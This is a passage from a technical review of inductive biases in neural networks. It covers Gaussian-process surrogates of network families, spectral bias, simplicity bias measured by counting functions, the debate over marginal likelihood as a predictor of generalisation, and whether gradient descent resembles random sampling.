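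Akata and colleagues checked for this by scoring the predictions of actual Gaussian processes. Even predictions from a squared exponential process were more probable under the Matérn 1/2 kernel. After they corrected for this effect, smoother kernels did better in some cases, although shorter lengthscales still did better than longer ones. With three or four input dimensions, the smoothest kernel scored highest, which the greater tolerance of rough kernels cannot explain.

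The same check would be useful for network families. A researcher can draw artificial "networks" from a process with a known smooth kernel, run the whole procedure on them and see whether it recovers that kernel. Li and colleagues fit the variance and the lengthscales instead of fixing them in advance, which should make the problem less severe. But if none of the available kernels suits the networks, the procedure may still select a rough one because misfit counts less against it.

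Akata and colleagues' results, like those for GPT-4, come from single trained networks, so they do not show how much networks vary between seeds. Further training can also change a language model's inductive biases. After fine-tuning on smooth functions, the smallest Qwen-3 model's predictions became more probable under smooth kernels.

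## What the fitted Gaussian processes show and predict

A fitted kernel that describes a family of networks well should reproduce biases already known from other work and predict facts about the networks that were not used in the fit. Li and colleagues tested both. In their experiments, the fitted kernels reproduce known behaviour on frequency and depth, and make new predictions about influential training points, the generalisation gap and the ranking of families. All of these are early results on small networks.

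### Low frequencies first

*Spectral bias* is a tendency to learn the slow variation in a target before the fast variation. Rahaman and colleagues and Xu and colleagues observed it at about the same time, as *Spectral methods* (2026) recounts. Rahaman and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a sum of ten sine waves,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i \sin(2\pi k_i x + \phi_i), \qquad k_i = 5, 10, \dots, 50$$

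with random phases $\phi_i$. The networks fitted the lower frequencies first, whatever the amplitudes $A_i$. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), one reason is that only a very small share of the possible weight settings gives a ReLU network strong high frequencies.

Li and colleagues trained 20 ReLU networks on sums of sines like this one and fitted kernels to their predictions at different stages of training. The early kernels contained mostly low frequencies, and higher ones appeared as training went on. By the end, the kernels mainly described the target, as in the earlier example of fifty networks that all learn the same sine wave. The order in which the frequencies appeared is evidence of a bias, because the targets contained all of them from the start and so do not explain it.

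For very wide networks, theory explains the order through the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. With a squared-error loss, the network's error splits into components, one for each eigenvector of this kernel. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, give the size of component $k$ after $t$ training steps as

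$$c_k(t) = (1 - \gamma\mu_k)^t\, c_k(0)$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\mu_k$ the eigenvalue. Low frequencies usually have larger eigenvalues. If $\gamma\mu_k$ is 0.1 for a low frequency and 0.001 for a high one, then after 50 steps 0.5% of the low-frequency error remains, compared with 95% of the high-frequency error.

How much learning slows as frequency rises depends on the network. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives that, in one simple case, the highest frequency learned grows as the fourth root of the number of iterations, so reaching a frequency ten times as high takes 10,000 times as many iterations. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) gives a rule of thumb with a much gentler slowdown, in which learning speed falls roughly in proportion to frequency. It also finds the bias in image generators, which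 end training with too much low-frequency content and too little fine texture.

### What spectral bias depends on

Mathematicians first proved that the bias exists for two-layer networks with evenly distributed inputs, and later extended the proofs to unevenly distributed inputs. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarises this work. Recent experiments mostly confirm the bias, but show that its strength varies with nearly every part of the training recipe.

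The strength of the bias depends on the activation function, the optimiser and the architecture. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the bias appears across many architectures but is weaker with ReLU units, whose kinks make it easier to represent functions that are not smooth. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) attributes the bias to optimisers such as Adam that use only the gradient, and reduces it with one that also uses curvature. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports more balanced learning with the Muon optimiser, but there "spectrum" refers to the principal components of the data, not frequencies in the input. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the learning of high frequencies with an architecture that receives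 sine and cosine features at several scales.

Spectral bias also depends on the data. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn the shape of their activation functions and are less prone to spectral bias, but *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) finds that the bias returns when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated. Combette and colleagues argue that networks favour the main directions of variation in their inputs, whatever their frequencies. Shifting the sine and cosine features given to the network changes which band of frequencies it learns first.

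Many families of neural networks learn low frequencies first, but this is not a general law. The result from 20 ReLU networks is evidence of this bias in one kind of family, but it can't show how much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from the optimiser. A researcher could use surrogates to separate the two by training families that differ only in their optimiser, stopping them at the same training error and comparing the frequencies in the surrogates' kernels.

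The order of learning affects generalisation only if training stops before the network has learned high-frequency information it needs, or if a low-frequency pattern is enough to fit the training data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes cases where networks rely on low frequencies in image tasks even though the relevant information is in the texture.

### Functions that vary too quickly in very deep networks

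The fitted kernels captured a second known behaviour, that very deep untrained networks produce functions that vary too quickly to make a sensible prior for smooth targets. Li and colleagues fitted kernels to untrained networks with between 16 and 512 layers, and found this behaviour at 256 layers for ReLU networks and 512 for sine networks.

To see how depth can have this effect, follow two similar inputs through a network. For infinitely wide layers of sine units without biases, the covariance between the two sets of responses changes from one layer to the next according to

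$$K_{\ell+1}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(K_\ell(x,x) + K_\ell(x',x')\right)} \sinh K_\ell(x,x')$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the weights. Combette and colleagues use this recursion to illustrate their theory. With a weight variance of 2, the variance of the responses settles at about 0.80. After that, the gap between the correlation and 1 grows by about 20% per layer while it is small. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9999 are down to about 0.9 after some 40 layers, and in a deep enough network their outputs are unrelated. The function then changes completely over a tiny distance.

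Physicists call this regime *chaotic*. In the opposite regime, *ordered*, all inputs end up with the same output. Deep networks keep differences between inputs usable only at a critical setting, which for sine units is a weight variance of 1 and no biases.

This theory lets the width go to infinity before the depth. In real networks with Gaussian weights, random deviations accumulate as the ratio of depth to width grows, and in experiments by Combette and colleagues they were visible once the ratio reached about 1. A network with 256 layers of 128 units has a ratio of 2. The theory also requires bounded activation functions, which excludes ReLU. A kernel fitted to actual networks needs neither assumption. But the surrogate assumes that network outputs are Gaussian, and this is least accurate for very deep, narrow networks, where the theory also fails.

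The experiment describes only untrained networks, so it shows the prior a very deep network starts with but not what such a network would learn.

### Which training points matter most

One can measure a training point's influence on a network by deleting the point, retraining and seeing how the prediction changes. Doing this for $n$ points takes $n$ extra training runs. With a Gaussian process, the same $n$ comparisons require only one matrix inverse.

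Let $C = K + \sigma_n^2 I$ be the covariance matrix of the training values and let $P = C^{-1}$. The joint density of the values is proportional to $\exp(-\frac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^\top P\,\mathbf{y})$. If we hold every value except $y_i$ fixed, the terms of the exponent that contain $y_i$ are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}P_{ii}\,y_i^2 - y_i\sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}\,y_j$$

This is the exponent of a normal distribution for $y_i$ given all the other values, and completing the square gives

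$$\text{mean} = y_i - \frac{[P\mathbf{y}]_i}{P_{ii}}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{P_{ii}}$$

The mean is the process's prediction at $x_i$ based on every point except $i$. Its distance from $y_i$ is the *leave-one-out error*, which is large when the other points predict $y_i$ poorly.

Li and colleagues calculated these predictions with kernels learned from networks, then compared them with the predictions of networks retrained without each point. The surrogate could identify influential points, but it exaggerated the influence of points at the boundary of the training data.

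A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three equally spaced training points all have the value 1, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.8. With a squared exponential kernel, the correlation between the outer two is then 0.41. The process predicts 1.14 at the middle point when that point is left out, and 0.67 at an end point when that one is left out instead. The error is more than twice as large at the end, although the data are flat. The middle point has a neighbour on each side, but the process has to extrapolate to an end point, and its prediction falls back towards its mean of zero as it moves away from the data. A network can represent a constant easily and might well continue the flat line.

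If that is the cause, the error comes from the zero mean, not the kernel. Setting the process's mean to the average of the training values would remove the error in this example, since both predictions would then be exactly 1. This would help less with a steep trend, where the mean would need a slope.

### Lengthscales and the generalisation gap

A network that generalises well should respond to the inputs that affect the target and ignore the others. Li and colleagues checked this using Matérn kernels that have a separate lengthscale for each input. They fitted one kernel to a dataset's true answers and another to the predictions of networks trained on it, then calculated the correlation between the two lists of lengthscales, which they call profiles. A high correlation means that the same inputs matter most for the true answers and the predictions.

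They did this for regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, using networks with four activation functions and three lengths of training (100, 200 and 1,500 steps). They then compared how well each dataset's profiles matched with its generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. Datasets with better-matching profiles tended to have smaller gaps. Across the combinations of activation function and training length, the Pearson correlation between profile match and gap ranged from −0.856 to −0.528. The correlations stayed moderately to strongly negative when Li and colleagues removed each dataset in turn, so no single dataset was responsible for the result.

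These correlations compare datasets with each other, so dataset size could produce them even if the profile match had no effect on generalisation. Lengthscales estimated from a small dataset are unreliable, which lowers the match, and networks trained on little data also tend to have a large gap. Evidence that small samples distort lengthscale estimates comes from *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022), which drew 100 datasets from a Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 4 and found that maximising the marginal likelihood consistently overestimated the lengthscale, especially with fewer than 20 points.

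A comparison within one dataset avoids this problem because every network has the same data. In a larger sweep over 32 combinations of training settings, Li and colleagues found the expected negative relation in five of seven datasets. If the relation in each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least five of the seven would be negative 23% of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence, and the strength of the relation within each dataset matters more.

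The two exceptions were the pendulum and protein datasets. The method allows the relation to break down in several ways. If all 32 settings produce nearly the same profile or nearly the same gap, the small differences that remain are mostly noise. Underfitting can also weaken or reverse the relation if the sweep includes many networks that have barely learned anything. These networks have similarly high training and test errors, so their gaps are close to zero even though their profiles may look nothing like the data's. Comparing the profile match with test error instead of the gap would show whether underfitting was responsible.

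The profile correlation also has limits. It ignores overall scale, so a family whose lengthscales are all twice the data's has a correlation of 1, although its functions are much too smooth. It is noisy when there are few inputs. With four inputs, two unrelated profiles drawn from normal distributions have a correlation above 0.5 a quarter of the time.

### Ranking families by marginal likelihood

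The last experiment uses the whole kernel instead of just its lengthscales. A surrogate fitted to a network family assigns a probability to any dataset, which is the marginal likelihood of the dataset's true answers. If the family's typical functions resemble the target, this probability should be high and the networks should learn the target well.

Li and colleagues tested this on synthetic problems with 50 networks per family. They trained the networks to measure test error but took the kernels from untrained ones. For the widest networks they used kernels derived from theory, and for the others they fitted spectral mixture kernels. These are the log marginal likelihoods:

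| Target | Hidden layers | Sine family | Rival family |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(0.5x)$ | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 146.01 | −2924.45 (error function) |
| Functions from untrained sine networks | Depth 4, width 16 | 181.58 | 131.30 (ReLU) |
| Functions from untrained ReLU networks | Depth 4, width 16 | 90.33 | 148.37 (ReLU) |
| $\sin(0.5x)$ with noise | 1 layer of 256 units | 63.28 | −662.81 (ReLU) |
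| $\sin(0.5x)$ with noise | 3 layers of 256 units | −368.57 | −1547.43 (ReLU) |

In all five rows, the family with the higher marginal likelihood had the lower test error. This held for both learning rates tried on the widest networks. In the last two rows it held for Adam at two learning rates and for ordinary gradient descent.

The tests were easy, though, because a researcher could have got all five right by picking the activation function that resembled the target. In four rows the target is a sine wave or comes from sine networks, and the sine family wins. The supplement presents the last two rows as a case where there is no prior reason to favour either family, but a single sine unit with a weight of 0.5 computes $\sin(0.5x)$ exactly.

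The kernels came from untrained networks, so a family's score was the same for every optimiser and learning rate, and the method in this form cannot help choose between training procedures. Every comparison was between two activation functions at the same depth. Three-layer networks had much lower marginal likelihoods than one-layer networks with the same activation function, but Li and colleagues did not test whether that difference predicts worse generalisation.

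Another choice is how much noise to add to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. In the last synthetic test, the ranking was the same with noise variances of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. For the UCI datasets, however, Li and colleagues used 0.5, at least 500 times as large.

Noise on that scale can reverse a ranking. For the three pairs of predictions used earlier to compare kernels, now treated as targets, the log marginal likelihood without noise was −4.03 for a correlation of 0.9 and −68.6 for a correlation of 0.9999. With a noise variance of 0.5, the scores become −6.81 and −6.57. The smoother kernel (correlation 0.9999) now scores slightly higher because noise can account for the small difference within each pair. A ranking on real data should therefore include scores for several noise levels, or use a noise level estimated separately for each family.

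### Whether marginal likelihood predicts generalisation

The most serious objection applies even when the noise level is right. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data are under the prior, whereas generalisation depends on how well the model predicts new data after learning. For example, suppose two models estimate the mean of some measurements with a known variance of 1. Both use a normal prior centred on zero, but one prior has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 100. After 20 measurements that average 1, their estimates differ by only about 0.0005. Yet the marginal likelihood is about ten times lower for the model with the wider prior, because that prior puts most of its probability on values far from the data.

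The chain rule of probability shows where such penalties come from:

$$\log p(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(d_i \mid d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$$

Each term measures how well the model predicts one data point from those before it. The first terms, where the model has almost no data to condition on, count as much as the last ones, though only the last ones resemble the situation of a trained model.

Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with curves made of nine sine and cosine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies with one that had only three. Given 100 data points, the nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was lower, at 28.9 compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. The nine-frequency model made better predictions from about 50 points onward, but its marginal likelihood remained lower until there were 297.

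They found a similar mismatch across 25 image classifiers. With a narrow prior on the weights, classifiers with higher marginal likelihoods tended to be more accurate. With wider priors the correlation became negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. These marginal likelihoods were approximate, and the approximation penalises networks with many weights, so part of the effect would not occur with Gaussian processes, whose marginal likelihood is exact. Another of their results applies more directly to the UCI rankings. When they set the noise of a Gaussian process too high, the marginal likelihood no longer tracked test performance as they varied a kernel parameter.

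An older paper, *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020), supports the other side. It linked the marginal likelihood of linear models to how quickly they learn, since the sum above is larger when predictions improve early. But Lotfi and colleagues show with a counterexample that a model can learn quickly and still have a low marginal likelihood if its first few predictions are poor enough.

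A better reply is that Li and colleagues estimate the surrogates' priors from the networks. In the example with nine frequencies, much of the trouble came from a prior that gave high frequencies the same weight as low ones. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with a prior that matched how they had generated the curves, the marginal likelihood favoured the nine-frequency model, which also predicted well with both little and much data. Estimating the priors makes it less likely that a family loses because someone chose a poor prior for it, though a family with a truly broad prior can still lose to one that generalises worse.

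Theory offers some support as well. *PAC-Bayes* bounds limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, and some tighten as the marginal likelihood rises. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point in reply to the criticism and calls the debate "far from concluded". Lotfi and colleagues answer that the guarantee fails if one tunes the prior to maximise the marginal likelihood of the same data. Such tuning is standard practice with Gaussian processes, but the synthetic rankings avoid it because their kernels come from untrained networks, which have not been fitted to the target. Comparing $k$ such families adds only $\log k$ to the penalty in the bound. However, the guarantee would cover the surrogate's predictions, and would extend to the networks only to the extent that they learn like the surrogate.

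*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) provides some evidence that a prior over functions can be informative about trained networks. It computes a PAC-Bayes bound from the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. For a large image classifier, the bound rose smoothly as more of the training labels were corrupted, and it correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty. But a popular measure based on the trained weights changed direction when the learning rate changed by a factor of ten, even though this had little effect on test error. Like the surrogates of untrained networks, the bound doesn't account for the optimiser or for *feature learning*, the development of new internal representations of the input during training.

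One possible improvement is the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which drops the early terms of the sum, so it scores only the later data points given the earlier ones. It correctly ranked the larger model higher in the nine-frequency example when conditioned on about 85 of the 100 points. Computing it for a surrogate would require no new training runs, because the posterior formulas already give predictions from part of a dataset.

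But ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection* points out that this score is very close to ordinary validation, which means training a model on part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. The post also found that the first version of the image-classifier experiments had mistakenly computed a validation loss instead of the conditional score. That loss, averaged over several sampled sets of weights, predicted test accuracy better than the corrected score did. In a response printed with the post, Lotfi and colleagues say that the error affected one panel of one figure and that most of their experiments used exact calculations. In the post's simple linear regression example, every criterion examined could pick the wrong model when data were scarce.

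A surrogate therefore has to do at least as well as validation. For networks as small as those in the synthetic tests, a researcher can train a few members of each family and measure their errors directly with little compute. Ranking families from untrained networks would save much more compute with large models, but the method has not yet been tried on them.

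## Measuring the preference for simple functions

Every model so far assumes a form for the family's distribution, such as a normal distribution, a mixture or a Gaussian process, and then estimates its parameters. When the possible inputs are few enough to list, researchers can avoid this assumption by drawing many networks at random and counting how often each function appears. They can then compare the counts with the complexity of the functions. "Simple" here usually means having a short description, whereas spectral bias favours functions that are simple in the sense of having low frequencies.

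### Counting functions

A single unit with two binary inputs outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of the four possible inputs. If the two weights and the bias are independent standard normal variables, the unit computes one of the two constant functions (always 0 or always 1) about 55% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the function were picked uniformly from the 16. Twelve other functions share the remaining probability, and the unit cannot compute the last two, "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite.

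In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues counted functions in this way for deep networks with seven binary inputs. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes its function completely, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. The *prior over functions* is the probability that a network with random weights $\Theta$ computes the function $f$:

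$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{N}(\Theta) = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\Theta)\, d\Theta$$

Here $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution of the initial weights, and the indicator is 1 when the network $\mathcal{N}(\Theta)$ computes $f$ and 0 otherwise. They estimated $P(f)$ from $10^8$ random draws of the weights of a network with ten layers of 40 units.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so they used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. A string of 128 zeros gets a low score and a string of coin flips a high one. Writing $K(f)$ for this score, they found that

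$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

for constants $a$ and $b$. This exponential decline is called *simplicity bias*. The formula is only an upper limit, so complex functions have to be rare but a simple function may be rare too.

Counting can measure the probabilities of only the most common functions. The average function has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, and $10^8$ draws will almost certainly miss any particular function that rare.

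### Weakening the bias

Earlier studies had found the same simplicity bias in ReLU networks, but changing the initial weights barely altered it. That made it hard to show that the bias, rather than some other property of the networks, caused them to generalise well. Mingard and colleagues used tanh units instead, whose output is a smooth step. Raising the standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakens the bias by moving a tanh network from the ordered regime into the chaotic one, where similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

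A modest weakening can have a large effect because complex functions are so numerous. The number of strings with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, the probability that a random network has complexity $K$ is

$$P(K) \propto 2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. With $\alpha = 0.9$, functions of complexity 130 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 30.

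For $\sigma_w = 1$, the measured $P(K)$ was nearly flat. For $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were still an estimated $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This factor, about $2^{83}$, was too small to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity, so random networks nearly always computed complex functions.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. Across 1,000 random initialisations per target, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ generalised much better than the chaotic networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ when the target was simple. The $\sigma_w = 1$ networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks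 typically learned more complex ones. The advantage of the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks shrank as the target became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

In another test, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. This helped the uniform learner, whose error rose steadily as the limit increased beyond the target's complexity. It made little difference to the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$, which rarely found complex solutions even without a limit.

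The bias can also be too strong. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a 2025 thesis, Mingard reports that the prior of many well-initialised networks follows *Zipf's law*, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. Under this law, the most common function of seven binary inputs would have a probability of about 1.1%. Mingard argues that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner with a flatter prior has excess variance, while one with a steeper prior misses many targets. Mingard also proves that certain kernel methods have Zipfian priors, but the evidence for finite-width networks is experimental. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes how researchers exploited the strong simplicity bias of transformers to construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn. Researchers have also fitted a complexity penalty to transformers directly.

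### Predicting trained networks

The prior describes untrained networks. To predict what trained ones do, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate $P(f \mid S)$, the posterior probability of $f$ given a training set $S$. Because they trained every network to zero error, the likelihood $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ fits $S$ and 0 if it does not. The functions that fit $S$ therefore keep their relative prior probabilities. The marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is the probability that a random network fits $S$.

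Next they averaged over training sets of size $m$. If $f$ gives the wrong output on a share $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs, then approximately

$$\langle P(f \mid S)\rangle_m \approx \frac{P(f)\,(1-\epsilon(f))^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle_m}$$

For a training set of 64 inputs, a function that is wrong on two of the 128 possible inputs has a likelihood of $(126/128)^{64}$, or 0.37, and one that is wrong on 16 has a likelihood of about 0.0002. The formula is exact when inputs can repeat. These experiments use 64 distinct inputs, so the function with two errors has a likelihood of 0.25.

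There are far too many functions to apply this formula to each, so the researchers grouped them by complexity:

$$\langle P(K \mid S)\rangle_m \propto P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\epsilon_G(K))^m\big\rangle_5$$

The average is over the five functions with the lowest error at each complexity. These contribute most to the average because the likelihood falls so quickly as errors increase. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. The first factor depends only on the networks and the second only on the data.

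They compared these predictions with networks trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent, using 1,000 combinations of initial weights and training set for each condition. The formula captured the main trends for both values of $\sigma_w$, for three targets of low, medium and high complexity, and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 inputs. This is impressive because no parameters were fitted to trained networks. But the formula predicts only the complexity of the learned function, and two functions of the same complexity can disagree on many inputs.

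This is a Bayesian analysis of a population, but it does not fit a mixed-effects model or Gaussian process. In the three-level model, a function $f$ replaces the parameters $\theta_j$ of each network, and $P(f)$ replaces their distribution $p(\theta \mid \eta)$. The researchers set the architecture and $\sigma_w$, which correspond to $\eta$, so they had no population parameters to estimate. The same method would not work for networks with many more inputs, because hardly any function would appear twice.

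They also trained networks with two, five or ten layers on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, and test error rose with $\sigma_w$. They measured complexity by estimating how densely the boundaries between classes are packed, and random networks with larger $\sigma_w$ were more complex by this measure too. They could not calculate the likelihood for images, so these results are consistent with the theory but do not test its predictions.

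One can also sample networks and record only their test errors. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, define the amount of inductive bias a task requires as

$$I(\varepsilon) = -\log P(\text{test error} \le \varepsilon)$$

where the probability is over hypotheses drawn at random, in practice ones that already fit the training data. If one in 1,024 generalises well enough, the task requires ten bits. When good hypotheses are too rare to appear in the sample, they fit a chi-squared distribution to the errors and extrapolate to its tail. This gives a quantity of bias but no indication of which functions the bias favours, and the answer depends on the distribution from which one draws the hypotheses.

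### Architecture and initial weights

The prior depends on the combination of architecture and initialisation, although Mingard and colleagues describe it as determined by the architecture. In their main comparison, the prior changes when they vary only the scale of the initial weights and keep the layers and units the same. With ReLU units, the same change in scale has almost no effect.

Bencomo and colleagues went further by replacing random initial weights with meta-learned ones. For each of the four architectures, they tried 16 combinations of depth and width. After a first round of meta-learning, they chose the best combination, trained it to convergence, and repeated the process for ten seeds. One of the three tasks was recognising handwritten characters. In another, networks learned simple concepts, such as "red and not striped", from a few labelled examples of 16 objects that differed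 in four features. The networks received each object either as an image or as four bits.

This table gives the range of average accuracies across all seven combinations of architecture and input format:

| Labelled examples | Random initial weights, 200 training steps | Meta-learned initial weights, one step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5% to 73.4% | 82.3% to 85.8% |
| 10 | 77.5% to 85.9% | 93.5% to 94.7% |
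| 15 | 85.9% to 90.8% | 95.5% to 96.5% |

With five examples, the gap between the best and worst accuracies fell from 9.9 percentage points to 3.5. Differences shrink as accuracies approach 100%, but this explains only part of the fall, because the gap in log-odds also fell, from 0.46 to 0.26.

The third task was modular arithmetic. In one version, the networks meta-learned from odd moduli and then had to learn the even moduli between them. With 20 examples and ten training steps, networks with random initial weights had mean squared errors from 5.3 to 35.4, depending on the architecture and input format. Networks with meta-learned initial weights had errors from 0.9 to 2.5.

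So for new tasks that resemble the earlier ones, initial weights can replace much of what an architecture contributes. But in the results on handwritten characters given earlier, the LSTM still stayed far behind the other architectures, and the transformer lost much more accuracy than the convolutional network when both had meta-learned only ancient alphabets. Meta-learning only Asian alphabets had a similar effect. The paper gives the transformer the same accuracy, 89.6%, after meta-learning all 30 alphabets, only European ones, or only Middle Eastern ones. Such a close match between separate training runs is surprising enough to need checking.

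Meta-learned weights could also do harm. When the new moduli were all larger than the old ones, LSTMs that received bit strings and 100 examples had an error of 112.8 after one step from meta-learned weights, compared with 37.6 after one step from random weights. The meta-learned LSTMs kept fitting curves that resembled the smaller moduli, even when the examples clearly did not fit such curves. A Bayesian learner whose prior gives almost no probability to the truth would behave similarly.

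### Is gradient descent like random sampling?

The distribution $P(f)$ can predict trained networks only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling would after discarding every network that fails to fit the data. The related *volume hypothesis* holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that don't, so gradient descent finds them without needing a bias of its own.

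Recent tests disagreed on whether typical networks that fit the training data generalise as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes on larger datasets, and found that typical solutions often generalised as well as trained networks or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that dataset size explained the conflict.

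They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, so that volume became a count of weight settings. No computer can check them all. Instead the researchers used the *Wang-Landau algorithm* to estimate $g(A, Q)$, the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. It takes a random walk by flipping a few weights at a time, and accepts each move with probability

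$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the accuracies after the move. Every visit to a pair of accuracies raises the current estimate for that pair, which pushes the walk towards rarer pairs. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are close to proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

These are the test accuracies for the smallest network. "Random sampling" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images:

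| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

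Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the dataset grows. When the dataset grew from 30 to 300 images, the gap narrowed in all 12 comparisons (three architectures, two datasets, and gradient descent with and without mini-batches). From 300 to 600 images, it widened in four comparisons, three of which involved the deeper network.

The conclusion also depends on how the advantage is measured. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, shows that on MNIST a typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as a trained network when both had 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. By that measure, gradient descent became more useful as the data grew. On Fashion-MNIST both measures fell. Even with 600 images, random sampling was less accurate than gradient descent in every comparison, and nobody knows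 whether the gap would close with more data or with ordinary continuous weights.

Mingard's thesis compares gradient descent with random sampling in more detail, using a Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks to represent the sampling. With 10,000 training images from a two-class version of MNIST, the methods agreed well. One labelling of 100 test images had about half the probability under both, and the average test errors were 1.88% and 1.61%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average errors were again similar, but the methods got different images wrong. The Gaussian process misclassified two images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. The thesis attributes this difference to feature learning and concludes that $P(f)$ is not sufficient to understand generalisation.

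Gaussian process draws and trained networks also disagreed, in a different way, under a chaotic initialisation. With $\sigma_w = 5$ on MNIST, individual draws from the Gaussian process had an average error of 41%, while networks trained with Adam had an error of about 10%. A majority vote over many draws would also have had an error of about 10%. Training therefore found a function close to the centre of the distribution instead of a typical draw. This seems to conflict with the experiment on seven binary inputs, where the sampling formula worked even for $\sigma_w = 8$. However, that experiment compared only distributions of complexity, on a much smaller problem, so it might not have detected the difference.

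Random sampling is therefore a reasonable first approximation for wide networks on easy tasks. The optimiser adds its own bias when data are scarce, the network learns new features, or the initial weights are large.

### Is "simple" the same as "short"?

Mingard and colleagues interpret volume in weight space as a preference for short descriptions. Critics from *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, argue that this is incomplete. Their subject is models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions, as in nearly all neural networks. For $n$ data points, the marginal likelihood of such a model is, up to a factor that stays bounded as $n$ grows,

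$$Z_n \approx e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\,\frac{(\log n)^{m-1}}{n^{\lambda}}$$

where $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss at the best parameters $w_0$, $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient* and $m$ is a whole number called its multiplicity (not the training-set size used earlier). In a regular model, where every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model it can be much smaller. It describes how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss.

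Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The loss stays below 0.0001 while $w$ is between −0.01 and 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, it stays below 0.0001 between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval ten times as wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Both models have one weight, but the second counts as simpler under the Bayesian posterior.

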